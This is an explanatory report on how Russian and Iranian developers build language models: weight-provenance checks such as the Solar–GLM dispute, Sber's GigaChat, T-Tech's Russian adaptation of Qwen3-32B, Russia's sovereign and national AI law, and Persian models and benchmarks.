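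A dispute in South Korea shows how such a comparison works. On January 1, 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. He had found that the weights that set the scale of the numbers in each layer were over 96% similar in the two models. Upstage opened its full training record at a public session on January 2, and he apologized on January 3, as Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported.

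Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. The first analysis used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Scale weights are nearly all positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. The second analysis subtracted each list's average first, leaving only how the values vary around it. The correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. It stayed near 1.0 for a model that was built on GLM and was about 0.02 for an unrelated Microsoft model. These weights are a tiny fraction of a model, so Sionic AI recommends using broader methods before drawing a final conclusion.

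Sber has published enough for outsiders to make the same sort of comparison with DeepSeek. If the designs differ too much for a direct match, researchers can test statistically whether two models started from separate random weights. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, these tests can identify derived parts even after structural changes.

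If the intermediate checkpoints of Sber's version 3.5 begin early enough, outsiders could use them as another check on whether the model was trained from scratch. A model that starts from random weights predicts text very badly at first and improves gradually, whereas one that starts from a finished model predicts well almost immediately. The tokenizer is weaker evidence. Sber's developers built more than a hundred candidates for the 20B model and picked the best, but T-Tech also adapted its tokenizer to Russian while building on Qwen's weights.

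Nobody is known to have published either check. ai-sage's Hugging Face page for the collection showed eight downloads of the checkpoints in one month in the summer of 2026.

Tests that use only a model's answers would be less conclusive. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) put 250 fixed questions to 32 open-weight models and measured how much the models' likeliest words overlapped. Unrelated models scored 0.22 on average and models built on the same base scored 0.39, but models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48. A strong resemblance between GigaChat and DeepSeek could therefore come from similar training text rather than shared weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers an exact test, but it requires the order in which the original developer fed in its training data, which only DeepSeek could supply.

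Sber's claim is probably true, especially for 3.5, because no known Chinese model of similar size has the same mix of layers, so there was no obvious set of weights to copy. But the claim still rests mostly on the company's word. Yandex gave outsiders more evidence in 2022, when it published YaLM's training logs alongside the weights, according to the file history in Yandex's *yalm-100b* (2022). For YandexGPT 5 Lite, Yandex posted the final weights and the tokenizer but no checkpoints or logs.

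### Text written by other models

A model trained from scratch can still learn much of what it knows from a foreign model, through synthetic text. Such text made up very little of the data for Sber's 20B model, which was trained on 9 billion distinct synthetic tokens, each repeated about nine times. Sber reports about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens for GigaChat 3, but sources disagree on the total. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives 14 trillion tokens and immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* gives more than 20 trillion, perhaps because training was still going on. Synthetic text therefore made up roughly a quarter to two fifths of the data, depending on which total is right.

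The synthetic data includes questions and answers based on existing documents, notes that a model inserted into texts, and millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions. The problems follow PromptCoT, a method from researchers in Hong Kong and at the Chinese company Ant Group. Sber does not name the model that wrote the data. It could have been an earlier GigaChat, but a stronger open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba would have been free and legal to use, and probably better at hard mathematics. Sber also used unnamed language models to judge its post-training data for version 3.1. To compare version 3.5 with GPT-5, it used the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 as the judge.

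If Chinese models generated Sber's synthetic training text, Sber's models would have inherited some of their mistakes and blind spots. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, Sber would keep the text and teacher models it already had but lose access to newer, better teacher models. Sber may have reduced its reliance on synthetic text, as Mitchell reports that the enlarged dataset for version 3.5 focused on text written by people. Language models still filtered part of that text, including the pages from Common Crawl, a public American web archive.

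### Why Sber and Yandex publish weights

Yandex presented its 2022 release of YaLM as a way to help researchers. The company wrote that training such a model cost millions of dollars, so only large firms could do it, and that the field would slow down unless those firms shared their methods. Meta had given a similar reason for releasing its own model a month earlier. Yandex also had reason to want good publicity abroad, since its chief executive had just resigned after the European Union sanctioned him.

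Sber talks more about Russia. Andrey Belevtsev, who runs the bank's technology development, said at the November 2025 release that Sber wanted to be "an open foundation for the entire country." He said any Russian company could run the models on its own machines and train them further on confidential data without showing it to anyone, which he called real technological sovereignty. He also said that corporate customers would soon get a version of Ultra optimized for on-premises use, so releasing the free weights also promotes a paid product. Sber's ambition had grown by July 2026, when Frolov said he hoped that other people's products and research would build on the models "far beyond Sber." Mitchell interprets this as an attempt to gather developers around Sber's technology so that they rely less on Western platforms.

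Critics doubt that Sber's releases will succeed or that they are sincere. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the 20B family would struggle in a crowded market for small open models. Duo:Uno see the releases as cover for wasted public money and estimate that a comparable model would cost about a million dollars to make from DeepSeek's weights. That estimate assumes that Sber copied DeepSeek, which Duo:Uno failed to show. A simpler reason for doubt is that Russian companies can already download good Chinese models for free, so Sber has to offer something those models lack, such as better Russian or a supplier that Moscow trusts.

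### Who downloads them

Hugging Face's download counts suggest that the large models are little used. In the summer of 2026, the site showed 552 downloads a month for the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and about 2,000 for all five entries in the collection combined. The main version had 1,308 downloads in a different month. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra had 195 a month. Alibaba's most popular small models get millions of downloads a month.

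The large GigaChat models are downloaded less than the small ones, partly because of their size. Sber's sample commands run the large 3.5 model on eight AI chips and the large 3.1 model on sixteen across two machines, which is hardware few users have. In March 2026, ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025) listed about 4,000 downloads a month for the small Lightning model and 595 for the Ultra preview, and ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-GGUF*, a version of Lightning's successor for ordinary computers, had 3,779.

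None of these figures shows where the users are. One automated system can add many downloads, and the counts exclude copies downloaded from other sites. The GigaChat team has a page for the 20B model on GitVerse, a Russian code-hosting site, so Hugging Face's numbers may leave out some Russian users. Hugging Face does not track downloads of YaLM-100B. On GitHub, 3,755 people had bookmarked it and 296 had copied its code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *YaLM 100B*. Developers have also tuned YandexGPT 5 Lite for their own tasks, and *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite* collects some of the results.

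## Russian models built on Chinese and American ones

Apart from Sber and Yandex, most Russian developers don't pretrain large models. They download a foreign one, now usually Alibaba's Qwen, and train it further in Russian. The best-documented example is T-pro 2.0, which T-Tech, the technology arm of T-Bank, released in July 2025 along with half a million of its training examples. The US Treasury had imposed blocking sanctions on T-Bank two years earlier, when it was called Tinkoff. T-Tech started from Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model with an Apache 2.0 license. Alibaba had released it less than three months before, as one of eight open-weight models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off, according to *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*.

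### Replacing part of the vocabulary

Qwen's tokenizer starts with very small pieces of text and joins them in pairs, following a fixed list of merges. Common words become one token, while rarer ones remain split into several. Qwen3 needs an average of 3.12 tokens per word on Russian Wikipedia but only 1.68 on English Wikipedia, partly because Russian words are longer and have many endings. The model does a full calculation for every token, so it needs nearly twice as much computation per word in Russian.

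T-Tech collected about 35,700 candidate tokens containing Cyrillic letters from four tokenizers, including Qwen3's and one of OpenAI's. The tokenizer builds longer tokens by merging shorter ones, so T-Tech added the merges needed to produce the candidates. After four rounds of this, about 95% of them were usable. To keep the vocabulary the same size, T-Tech deleted 34,000 rarely used tokens. It kept all Cyrillic and purely Latin tokens, as well as punctuation and very short tokens, so most of the deleted tokens must have been in other scripts or have mixed several kinds of character.

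The average Russian word now takes 2.38 tokens, about a quarter fewer than before, while the average for English is unchanged. GigaChat's 20B model, which has a tokenizer that Sber designed for Russian, uses 2.49 tokens per Russian word.

Each token has its own weights, and Alibaba had trained the model without the new tokens. T-Tech therefore had to train the model further before it could use the new vocabulary. The model's errors fell steeply over the first 4 billion tokens of that training and then leveled off.

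To check whether the new tokenizer hurt quality, T-Tech trained two smaller models that differed only in their tokenizers. The one with the new tokenizer scored 0.574 on MERA, a Russian set of tests, and the other scored 0.560. The whole difference comes from one programming test, and without it both average about 0.57. As T-Tech intended, the new vocabulary let models process Russian with less compute and had little effect on overall quality.

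### Training on larger models' answers

T-Tech calls the next stage midtraining. It used 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, 49% of them Russian and 36% English, with code and Russian–English translations making up the rest. The instructions came from public datasets, forums, real conversations with assistants, and exercises that language models had written from books and web pages. In the largest categories, T-Tech discarded 70–90% of the raw examples as too similar to others. It then distilled from an open-weight teacher by having Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen3 model, rewrite the final answer in every remaining example.

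*T-pro 2.0* also describes a trial in which T-Tech replaced some of the instructions with ordinary web pages, Wikipedia and code, and got worse results. On a Russian translation of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model scored 0.47 with the mixed data and 0.63 with instructions alone. One likely reason is that Alibaba published the 32-billion-weight model only as a finished assistant, without the base model. Training a finished assistant on raw text tends to undo some of what it has learned about answering questions.

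For supervised fine-tuning, T-Tech started with 14 million instructions, mostly in English, and cut them to 468,000. Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 supplied eight candidate answers to each, and a reward model, which scores answers, picked the best. T-Tech made the reward model from another copy of Qwen3-32B. It learned from pairs of answers to give each answer a score r, so that

P(A is better than B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

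where σ is the sigmoid, as before. Labeling every possible pair would have been expensive, so T-Tech ran knockout tournaments. With 16 answers, for example, a knockout takes 15 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 120.

T-Tech used about 30,000 further examples to teach the model reasoning. It had the teacher and its own partly trained model attempt each problem eight times, and kept the problems on which the teacher did moderately better. The smaller model had little to learn if the two did equally well, and probably couldn't learn from the teacher's solution if the gap was very wide. For open-ended questions, T-Tech used the shortest of the teacher's three best solutions, to discourage rambling. Fine-tuning took nine hours on 32 export-controlled Nvidia H100s.

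In the last stage, T-pro generated 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions. T-Tech used the reward model to pick the best and worst answers in each set, then trained T-pro on these pairs with DPO, which Sber also uses. T-Tech did no online reinforcement learning.

T-Tech also trained a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead for T-pro to check. This makes generation about 1.85 times as fast on average, with larger gains on technical text, which is easier to predict. With both the draft model and the new vocabulary, T-pro should produce about 2.4 times as many Russian words per second as plain Qwen3-32B on the same chip, although anyone could add a draft model to Qwen3 too.

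### How little of the training was Russian

According to T-Tech, Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens. T-Tech's midtraining used 40 billion, or about 0.1% as many. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the pretraining took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the midtraining about 7.7 × 10²¹. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 32 H100s could do the midtraining in a week but would need 17 years for the pretraining.

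T-Tech also needed compute for the teacher to rewrite the answers. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, so even if the answers had made up all 40 billion tokens, rewriting them would have added less than a quarter to the compute used for midtraining. However, generation uses chips less efficiently than training.

T-Tech influenced the model's behavior more than the token count suggests, because the late stages of training largely determine the model's tone, language and what it refuses. But even in those stages, the answers and the reward model came from Chinese models. T-Tech mainly contributed the vocabulary, the choice and filtering of examples, and the preference training.

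### What T-Tech gained

In 2025, T-Tech tested T-pro against the model it was built on and several others. The table shows the main results, with reasoning mode on for the models that have it.

| Test | T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | RuadaptQwen3-32B | GigaChat 2 Max | YandexGPT 5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | 0.660 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.670 | – | – |
| MaMuRAMu | 0.851 | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.864 | – | – |
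| ruMMLU-Pro | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.604 | – |
| Arena Hard Ru | 91.1 | 83.95 | 68.4 | 61.4 | 19.1 | 95.7 |
| WildChat Hard Ru | 72.6 | 59.6 | 41.5 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 90.3 |
| Arena Hard 2, hard prompts | 53.5 | 46.4 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 73.6 |
| Arena Hard 2, creative writing | 64.2 | 53.7 | 19.4 | 27.1 | 2.6 | 90.3 |
| T-Math | 0.541 | 0.529 | 0.444 | 0.142 | 0.130 | 0.619 |
| ruAIME 2024 | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.575 | 0.102 | 0.062 | 0.800 |
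| ruAIME 2025 | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.450 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.800 |
| ruMATH-500 | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.450 | 0.702 | 0.682 | 0.972 |
| ruGPQA Diamond | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.475 | 0.354 | 0.763 |
| ruLCB (programming) | 0.563 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.690 |
| Vikhr Math | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.528 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.864 |
| Vikhr Physics | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.469 |

The first three tests mostly cover knowledge and language. In the next four, a language model judges the tested model's answers against those of a reference model. The rest cover mathematics, science and programming. RuadaptQwen3-32B is another Russian adaptation of the same Qwen model. Its score of 0.450 on ruMATH-500 is probably a misprint, since it repeats the figure for ruAIME 2025 and the model did better on harder problems.

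T-pro clearly beats Qwen3-32B in dialogue, but the two are about even in reasoning. On T-Math, a set of 331 problems that T-Tech compiled from Russian school olympiads, T-pro scores 0.541 and Qwen3-32B scores 0.529, a difference of four problems. On ruGPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B is ahead by three questions. Chance could easily explain both differences.

The gain on MERA is larger but may be partly due to the format of the answers. The model card for T-pro's predecessor, *T-pro-it-1.0*, reports a MERA score of 0.629, compared with 0.578 for the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. If all of MERA's tests count equally, about three fifths of the difference came from the programming test ruCodeEval, where Qwen solved only 6% of the problems at the first attempt. But Qwen did slightly better than T-pro on a different programming test, so it could evidently program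 and probably lost marks on ruCodeEval for presenting its code in the wrong form.

### Why dialogue improved and reasoning did not

T-Tech trained T-pro directly for the qualities the dialogue tests measure. Clear, complete answers in natural Russian score higher on these tests, and T-Tech had used a reward model to select hundreds of thousands of answers for similar qualities. Qwen3-32B also had the most room to improve on these tests. With reasoning switched off, T-pro scored 76.4 on WildChat Hard Ru, which uses real requests from Russian speakers, compared with 51.9 for Qwen3-32B.

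Some of the gain may come from the choice of judge. T-Tech used DeepSeek-V3.1 to score the answers. That model is a successor to DeepSeek-V3, which generated some of T-pro's training answers, and language models tend to score text higher when it resembles their own. Having Russian readers compare the answers would show how much of the improvement is real.

Skill in mathematics comes mostly from pretraining and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Alibaba had already done both, and the skill transfers well between languages. T-pro scored 0.765 on the 2024 AIME in English and 0.704 in Russian, so even perfect Russian would probably add only a few points. T-Tech added a small set of reasoning examples, but a teacher model from the same Qwen3 family wrote the solutions, so they left little new for T-pro to learn.

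Adapting Qwen to Russian without losing its reasoning ability took some skill. RuadaptQwen3-32B, which has a more Russian vocabulary, performed well below Qwen3-32B in mathematics.

T-pro's large lead over GigaChat 2 Max and YandexGPT 5 Pro in mathematics comes mostly from its reasoning mode. DeepSeek-V3, which has far more weights than T-pro but no reasoning mode, scored only 0.278 on the T-Math benchmark.

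DeepSeek-R1, with no adaptation for Russian, beat T-pro on 11 of the 12 tests run on both models. A company with enough hardware would therefore have done better to use R1 unmodified. But R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server full of AI chips, while T-Tech's public demonstration ran T-pro on one H100. Adaptation makes most sense for developers that are short of chips, as most Russian ones are.

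T-Tech did nothing to improve T-pro's tool use or its performance on long multi-step tasks, and expected it to match Qwen3-32B in these areas or do slightly worse. This weakness is more serious now than in 2025, because so much of the work people give language models is of this kind.

### From Llama and Mistral to Qwen

Most early Russian adaptations started from Western models. In 2023 the developer Ilya Gusev made Saiga by training Meta's Llama on Russian instructions, many from conversations that ChatGPT had generated. The Vikhr team began in 2024 with a model from the French company Mistral, giving it a Russian vocabulary and more pretraining. By the end of that year, the larger projects were moving to Qwen.

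| Project | Developer | Foreign starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga (2023) | Ilya Gusev | Llama |
| Ruadapt, early models (2023–2024) | Moscow State University researchers | Llama, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Vikhr (2024) | Vikhr team | Mistral 7B |
| T-pro 1.0 (December 2024) | T-Tech | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Ruadapt, later models (from 2024) | Moscow State University researchers | Qwen2.5, QwQ, Qwen3 |
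| T-pro 2.0 (July 2025) | T-Tech | Qwen3-32B |

Two other companies seem to have made the same choice. MTS AI, part of a large mobile operator, sells its main Cotype models as closed products but also has a small open model, Cotype Nano, which appears to be based on Qwen2.5. Avito, a classified-ads company, reportedly built its A-Vibe model on Qwen3.

Quality explains much of the move from Llama to Qwen. In the *T-pro-it-1.0* model card, Qwen2.5-32B beats Llama 3.3 by 0.578 to 0.567 on MERA and by 0.727 to 0.636 on Russian mathematics. Llama was slightly better in dialogue, but it has 70 billion weights and needs about twice the memory. Alibaba also offered a wide range of sizes, most under a license with fewer conditions than Meta's.

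As Qwen's Russian improved, T-Tech's extra training raised its scores by less. T-pro 1.0 beat its base model by almost 16 points on Arena Hard Ru, and T-pro 2.0 beat its base by 7. The two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable, since T-Tech could have changed the judge between releases. T-Tech also reduced the extra training it did before fine-tuning, from 140 billion tokens to 40 billion.

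Ruadapt's researchers work mainly on replacing models' vocabularies. They train weights for the new tokens on a base model and then transfer them to the finished assistant, so they don't have to repeat the instruction training. They think the method suits almost any language, and Iranian developers have adapted foreign models to Persian in broadly similar ways. One Ruadapt model, RuadaptQwen2.5-32B-Pro-Beta, starts from T-pro 1.0, so two Russian developers have modified Alibaba's weights. The project's audience is small, with four of its Qwen2.5 models each downloaded between about 600 and 2,600 times a month.

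Developers can also start from a Russian base model. According to *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite*, Vikhr fine-tuned YandexGPT 5 Lite partly on a synthetic dataset, GrandMaster-PRO-MAX. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated the answers in that dataset, so Vikhr's model still depended on foreign work.

### Where YandexGPT 5 Pro and Alice AI came from

Yandex pretrained YandexGPT 5 Lite itself, but its stronger models were probably built on foreign ones. Several secondhand accounts trace YandexGPT 5 Pro to Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex has never published the model's weights, so outsiders can't compare them with Qwen's, as they did with other models' weights to settle the dispute over Solar Open in South Korea. If these accounts are right, Yandex's extra training brought no visible benefit on ruMMLU-Pro, where T-Tech gave YandexGPT 5 Pro a score of 0.604, below the 0.637 it had earlier reported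 for Qwen2.5-32B. However, T-Tech competes with Yandex and may have run the two tests differently.

Yandex replaced YandexGPT with the Alice AI family on October 28, 2025. Its announcement, *Alice, what's new?* (2025), introduces models for text, image generation and image understanding, but the passage on the models does not say whose weights they started from. LLM Reference, a third-party directory, describes the text model in *Alice AI Models by Yandex* as a mixture of experts with hundreds of billions of parameters, and reports that Yandex started from open-source weights before doing "full pretraining" on its own data.

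If the directory is right, the starting weights were almost certainly foreign, because GigaChat 3 Ultra had not yet been released and Russia's only other large open model, YaLM-100B, is not a mixture of experts. The most likely source is a Chinese company, since Chinese developers had released most of the strong open models of that size, but Meta also had a suitable one.

"Full pretraining" would then mean continued pretraining, perhaps on a very large scale. Alice AI would be much more Yandex's own work than T-pro is T-Tech's if that training used a few trillion tokens, but not if it used 40 billion. Neither the token count nor the weights are public.

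### "Sovereign" and "national" models

A new Russian law on support for AI creates two special categories of model. A "sovereign" model may have only domestic components, while a "national" one may include open foreign components, as Гончарук (2026) reported in the state newspaper, in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on July 8, 2026, and the upper house approved it on July 17, according to Кузнецов (2026), in *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*. News of President Vladimir Putin's signature followed on July 26.

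In June, the office of Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for the bill, explained the difference between sovereign and national models, according to Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026). A sovereign model must be developed entirely in Russia. A national one may use open-source work if a Russian developer determines its "essential characteristics." Both must store and process data in Russia.

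The most detailed summary of the law is by praseodim (2026), a user of a Russian Linux forum, in *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»*. On this reading, the foreign components of a national model can include the model it was built from. T-pro could therefore qualify as national but not as sovereign. The same would be true of Alice AI if it began from foreign weights.

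The status brings real advantages:

- Developers may train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly available. Other developers have no such exemption and may need a license from each rights holder.
- The state gives these developers priority for support and access to data from government systems.
- Some organizations will have to use sovereign or national models. The government has yet to settle the full list, but it will probably include state bodies and critical infrastructure.

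In return, a model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values." An adapted Qwen model may still give some of the political answers that Alibaba trained into it, so passing the check could take more work for T-Tech than for a developer that controlled all of its model's training. The law covers only models with at least a billion weights. Its first provisions took effect on September 1, 2026, and the last take effect in March 2027. Organizations that already use other models where the new rules forbid them may keep them until September 2032.

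How much foreign work a national model may contain depends on the detailed rules. According to praseodim, the law requires a Russian company to determine and change the model's structure, software and adjustable weights. T-Tech can change all of these in its copy of Qwen3-32B, and has changed the vocabulary and the weights. But Alibaba decided how many layers the model has and how they work, so a strict official could conclude that T-Tech had not determined the structure.

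In August the government set criteria for national AI models. Only developers with full control of a model's key components would qualify, according to Sostav.ru's *Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям* (2026). CNews expected many AI companies not to qualify, in *Власти определились, какие ИИ-модели будут считать национальными* (2026). T-Tech has Alibaba's permission to change and sell Qwen, but Alibaba still owns the copyright in the original. The main question for every company that builds on Qwen is whether this arrangement counts as full control.

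In its paper, T-Tech recommends adapting strong multilingual models as a practical way to build good ones for languages with fewer resources. The finished model runs on Russian machines, so data stays in the country, and it keeps working whatever Alibaba does. The objection is that T-Tech could not have made Qwen3-32B and would have trouble replacing it with something better if Alibaba stopped publishing. T-Tech also can't be sure that the weights contain no hidden behavior, because nobody yet has a reliable way to detect it. Sber has a commercial interest in this objection, since strict rules would leave it with fewer competitors for state contracts.

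The digital ministry published draft rules for granting the two statuses in late November. The drafts also cover the use of state data for training, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026). Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026) reported that applying for a status and correcting any faults could cost Russian developers 498 million rubles, or about $6 million. That is a small sum for Sber but might discourage a small company. The drafts are open for public comment.

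Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027, according to *Шадаев* (Церковный, 2026). He wants them to have priority in education, health care, government and critical infrastructure. These appear to be the four fields where the ministry hopes to make Russian AI compulsory. Antipov (2026) reported that plan in *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила*, with the remark that foreign AI is sometimes better.

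GigaChat is the obvious candidate for one of the sovereign places, if officials accept its DeepSeek-style design and synthetic training text as domestic. Yandex is the natural candidate for the other, as the only other Russian company known to have pretrained large models from scratch. If Alice AI did start from foreign weights, Yandex would have to enter a different model. YandexGPT 5 Lite is large enough to count under the law, but with 8 billion parameters it is far weaker than the Chinese models that Russian hospitals and ministries can already download.

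## Iran: Persian models and a national platform under sanctions and war

No Iranian company is known to have published a large language model trained from scratch. Iranian developers mostly adapt small foreign models, as T-Tech does with Qwen, but they have far less hardware and usually start from American models. The government's main project is a national AI platform built with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where an air strike wrecked the data center in April 2026. The best evidence that Iranian state groups use language models involves ChatGPT and Gemini, which are not officially available in Iran.

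### Who makes Persian models

Persian models may come from outside Iran, since Persian has many speakers abroad and anyone can tune an open-weight model for it. The table gives the origins of some better-known models. Its entries for the five oldest projects draw on *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a test of Persian cultural knowledge from Georgetown University in Washington.

| Model | Maker | Starting model |
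|---|---|---|
| PersianLLaMA 13B (2023) | Iranian university researchers | Llama 2 |
| Maral (2023) | Muhammadreza Haghiri and a co-developer | Mistral 7B |
| PersianMind (2024) | University of Tehran researchers | Llama 2 7B |
| Dorna (2024) and Dorna2 | Part AI, a Tehran company | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| AVA-LLAMA (2024) | An individual developer | Llama 3 8B |
| Persian-Phi (2025) | Shahid Beheshti University, Tehran | Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini |
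| IbnSina-3B (2026) | Sina Meraji, probably outside Iran | None |

Individual developers have also tuned Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen for Persian, but the best-known projects have not moved to Qwen as the Russian ones did. Some Iranian models are harder to trace. Iranmanesh and colleagues could not test one called Matina because its makers had not released it. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) reports that Rakhsh AI, a chatbot from a small Iranian team, runs on the country's domestic internet, but the article does not name the model the chatbot was built on.

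*Persian-Phi* shows what a university can do with few chips. Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) decided against training from scratch because Persian has too little good text and the hardware costs too much. They started from a 3.8-billion-parameter English model whose tokenizer splits Persian into single letters. Adding 4,921 Persian tokens to the tokenizer cut one sample sentence from 30 tokens to 14.

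To save computing, the team used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes a layer's table of weights, W, and trains only a correction made from two thin tables, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

A 3,072-by-3,072 matrix W holds about 9.4 million numbers. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they hold only about 25,000. The team used rank 4 for a warm-up on 500 million tokens of children's stories in English and Persian, then a higher rank for Persian web text. The team trained the new tokens' weights in full.

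American companies supplied the starting weights, and their tools also produced some of the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the children's stories, and the team translated them with Google Translate. For Persian news, the team kept only articles from YJC, an agency that belongs to Iran's state broadcaster, because YJC's coverage was broad.

### A Persian model trained from scratch

Iranian researchers have trained small language models from scratch for years, but most were encoders, which classify or compare texts and can't write them. *FaBERT* (2024), for example, describes an encoder with 124 million weights, trained on Persian blogs.

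IbnSina-3B, released in September 2026, can hold a conversation. Its model card, ibnsina-llm's *ibnsina-3b*, lists Sina Meraji as the sole author. Meraji copied the general design of Qwen3 but started from random weights and trained the model on 99.6 billion tokens, roughly two passes over 48 billion distinct tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a quarter of what T-Tech used for T-pro's midtraining alone. Meraji's eight H100s could have completed the training in about a week at 40% of their peak speed.

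The model probably comes from outside Iran. Meraji lists no Iranian institution, and one entry in the change log uses Japan time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the training and tests under Meraji's direction, and Anthropic does not serve Iran. This evidence is not conclusive, and some people in Iran do get around that restriction.

IbnSina-3B encodes Persian efficiently, using 1.29 tokens per word against 1.73 for Qwen3.5, but it did little better than guessing on a Persian multiple-choice test. It scored 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%, and 23.7% on the mathematics and logic questions. Meraji recommends it for writing, summarizing and translation, and warns against relying on it for facts. ibnsina-llm promised a version with 30 billion weights.

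Iranian developers are short of Persian text as well as chips. Matina's developers collected 73 billion tokens of Persian, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 500 times as many tokens in all languages. An Iranian developer could fill the gap with English, as Sber did, but would then need much more hardware.

### Persian specialists against general models

*MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models on 19 sets of Persian questions. The team wrote or collected 13 of the sets and translated the other six from English, changing names and details to suit Iran. Three lawyers with doctorates wrote the questions on Iranian law, and clergy helped with those on Shia, Sunni and Zoroastrian rules. The largest set has nearly 50,000 questions from Iranian olympiads, university entrance tests and professional exams.

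The table shows some of the results, in percent. The overall score is the average of six categories, three of which appear here.

| Model | Overall | Persian language | Law and religion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.3 | 60.3 | 33.4 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.3 | 68.4 | 30.5 | 63.2 |
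| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5 | 63.1 | 31.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 53.4 | 28.8 | 50.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51.1 | 55.0 | 31.0 | 51.6 |
| **Hormoz-8B** | 50.5 | 54.4 | 29.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 49.1 | 31.2 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 46.9 | 32.9 | 48.5 |
| **Dorna2** | 47.7 | 45.9 | 31.7 | 45.6 |
| **Dorna** | 45.3 | 42.6 | 27.2 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.3 | 37.1 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| **PersianMind** | 35.1 | 39.2 | 26.8 | 35.2 |
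| **Maral** | 34.7 | 33.8 | 26.3 | 31.7 |

The five Persian models, in bold, all did worse than the best general models of similar size. Dorna and Dorna2 scored below the Llama models they were built on, even on Persian grammar, proverbs and literature. PersianMind, with 7 billion weights, did about as well overall as a newer Llama with 1 billion. Hormoz did best of the five and slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B. Its scores in all six categories are within two points of those of Aya Expanse 8B, from the Canadian company Cohere, so it may be a lightly tuned copy of that model.

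Researchers from Part AI, which makes Dorna, helped write the study, and the company supplied computing power. This makes the finding more credible, because Part AI had an interest in a better result. Farsi and colleagues suggest that Dorna did worse than Llama because Part AI had not trained it on reasoning or mathematics. That explanation fits poorly, because Dorna scored less than one point below Llama in the category that includes mathematics but almost seven points below it in general knowledge. Fine-tuning may have overwritten some of Llama's general knowledge, a common problem when the new training material is narrow.

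The tests mostly use multiple-choice questions, so they would not measure an improvement in how naturally a model writes Persian. T-pro's largest improvement over Qwen in Russian was in how naturally it wrote. Dorna did beat Llama by almost four points in reading comprehension. Even so, an Iranian developer in 2025 would have done better to start with Gemma or Qwen than with Llama, and many users would have done better with an unmodified model.

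Foreign models still have large gaps in their knowledge of Iran. Only GPT-4.1 scored above 50% on law and religion. An Iranian ministry that wanted reliable answers about the country's laws would have to train a foreign model further or give it the relevant texts with each question.

### The national platform

Officials demonstrated the platform to Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, in January 2025 and unveiled a prototype on March 15. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reported that nearly 100 researchers and experts had worked on it. The plan was to test it during 2025, open it to selected users and then the public, and release the final version in March 2026.

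Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes involved, claimed at the unveiling that "we are not taking any API from any foreign platform." An API lets one program use another, in this case over the internet. Rabiei also claimed that the platform would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the outside world. Vice President Hossein Afshin said that sanctions could no longer stop the project because Iran already had the technology.

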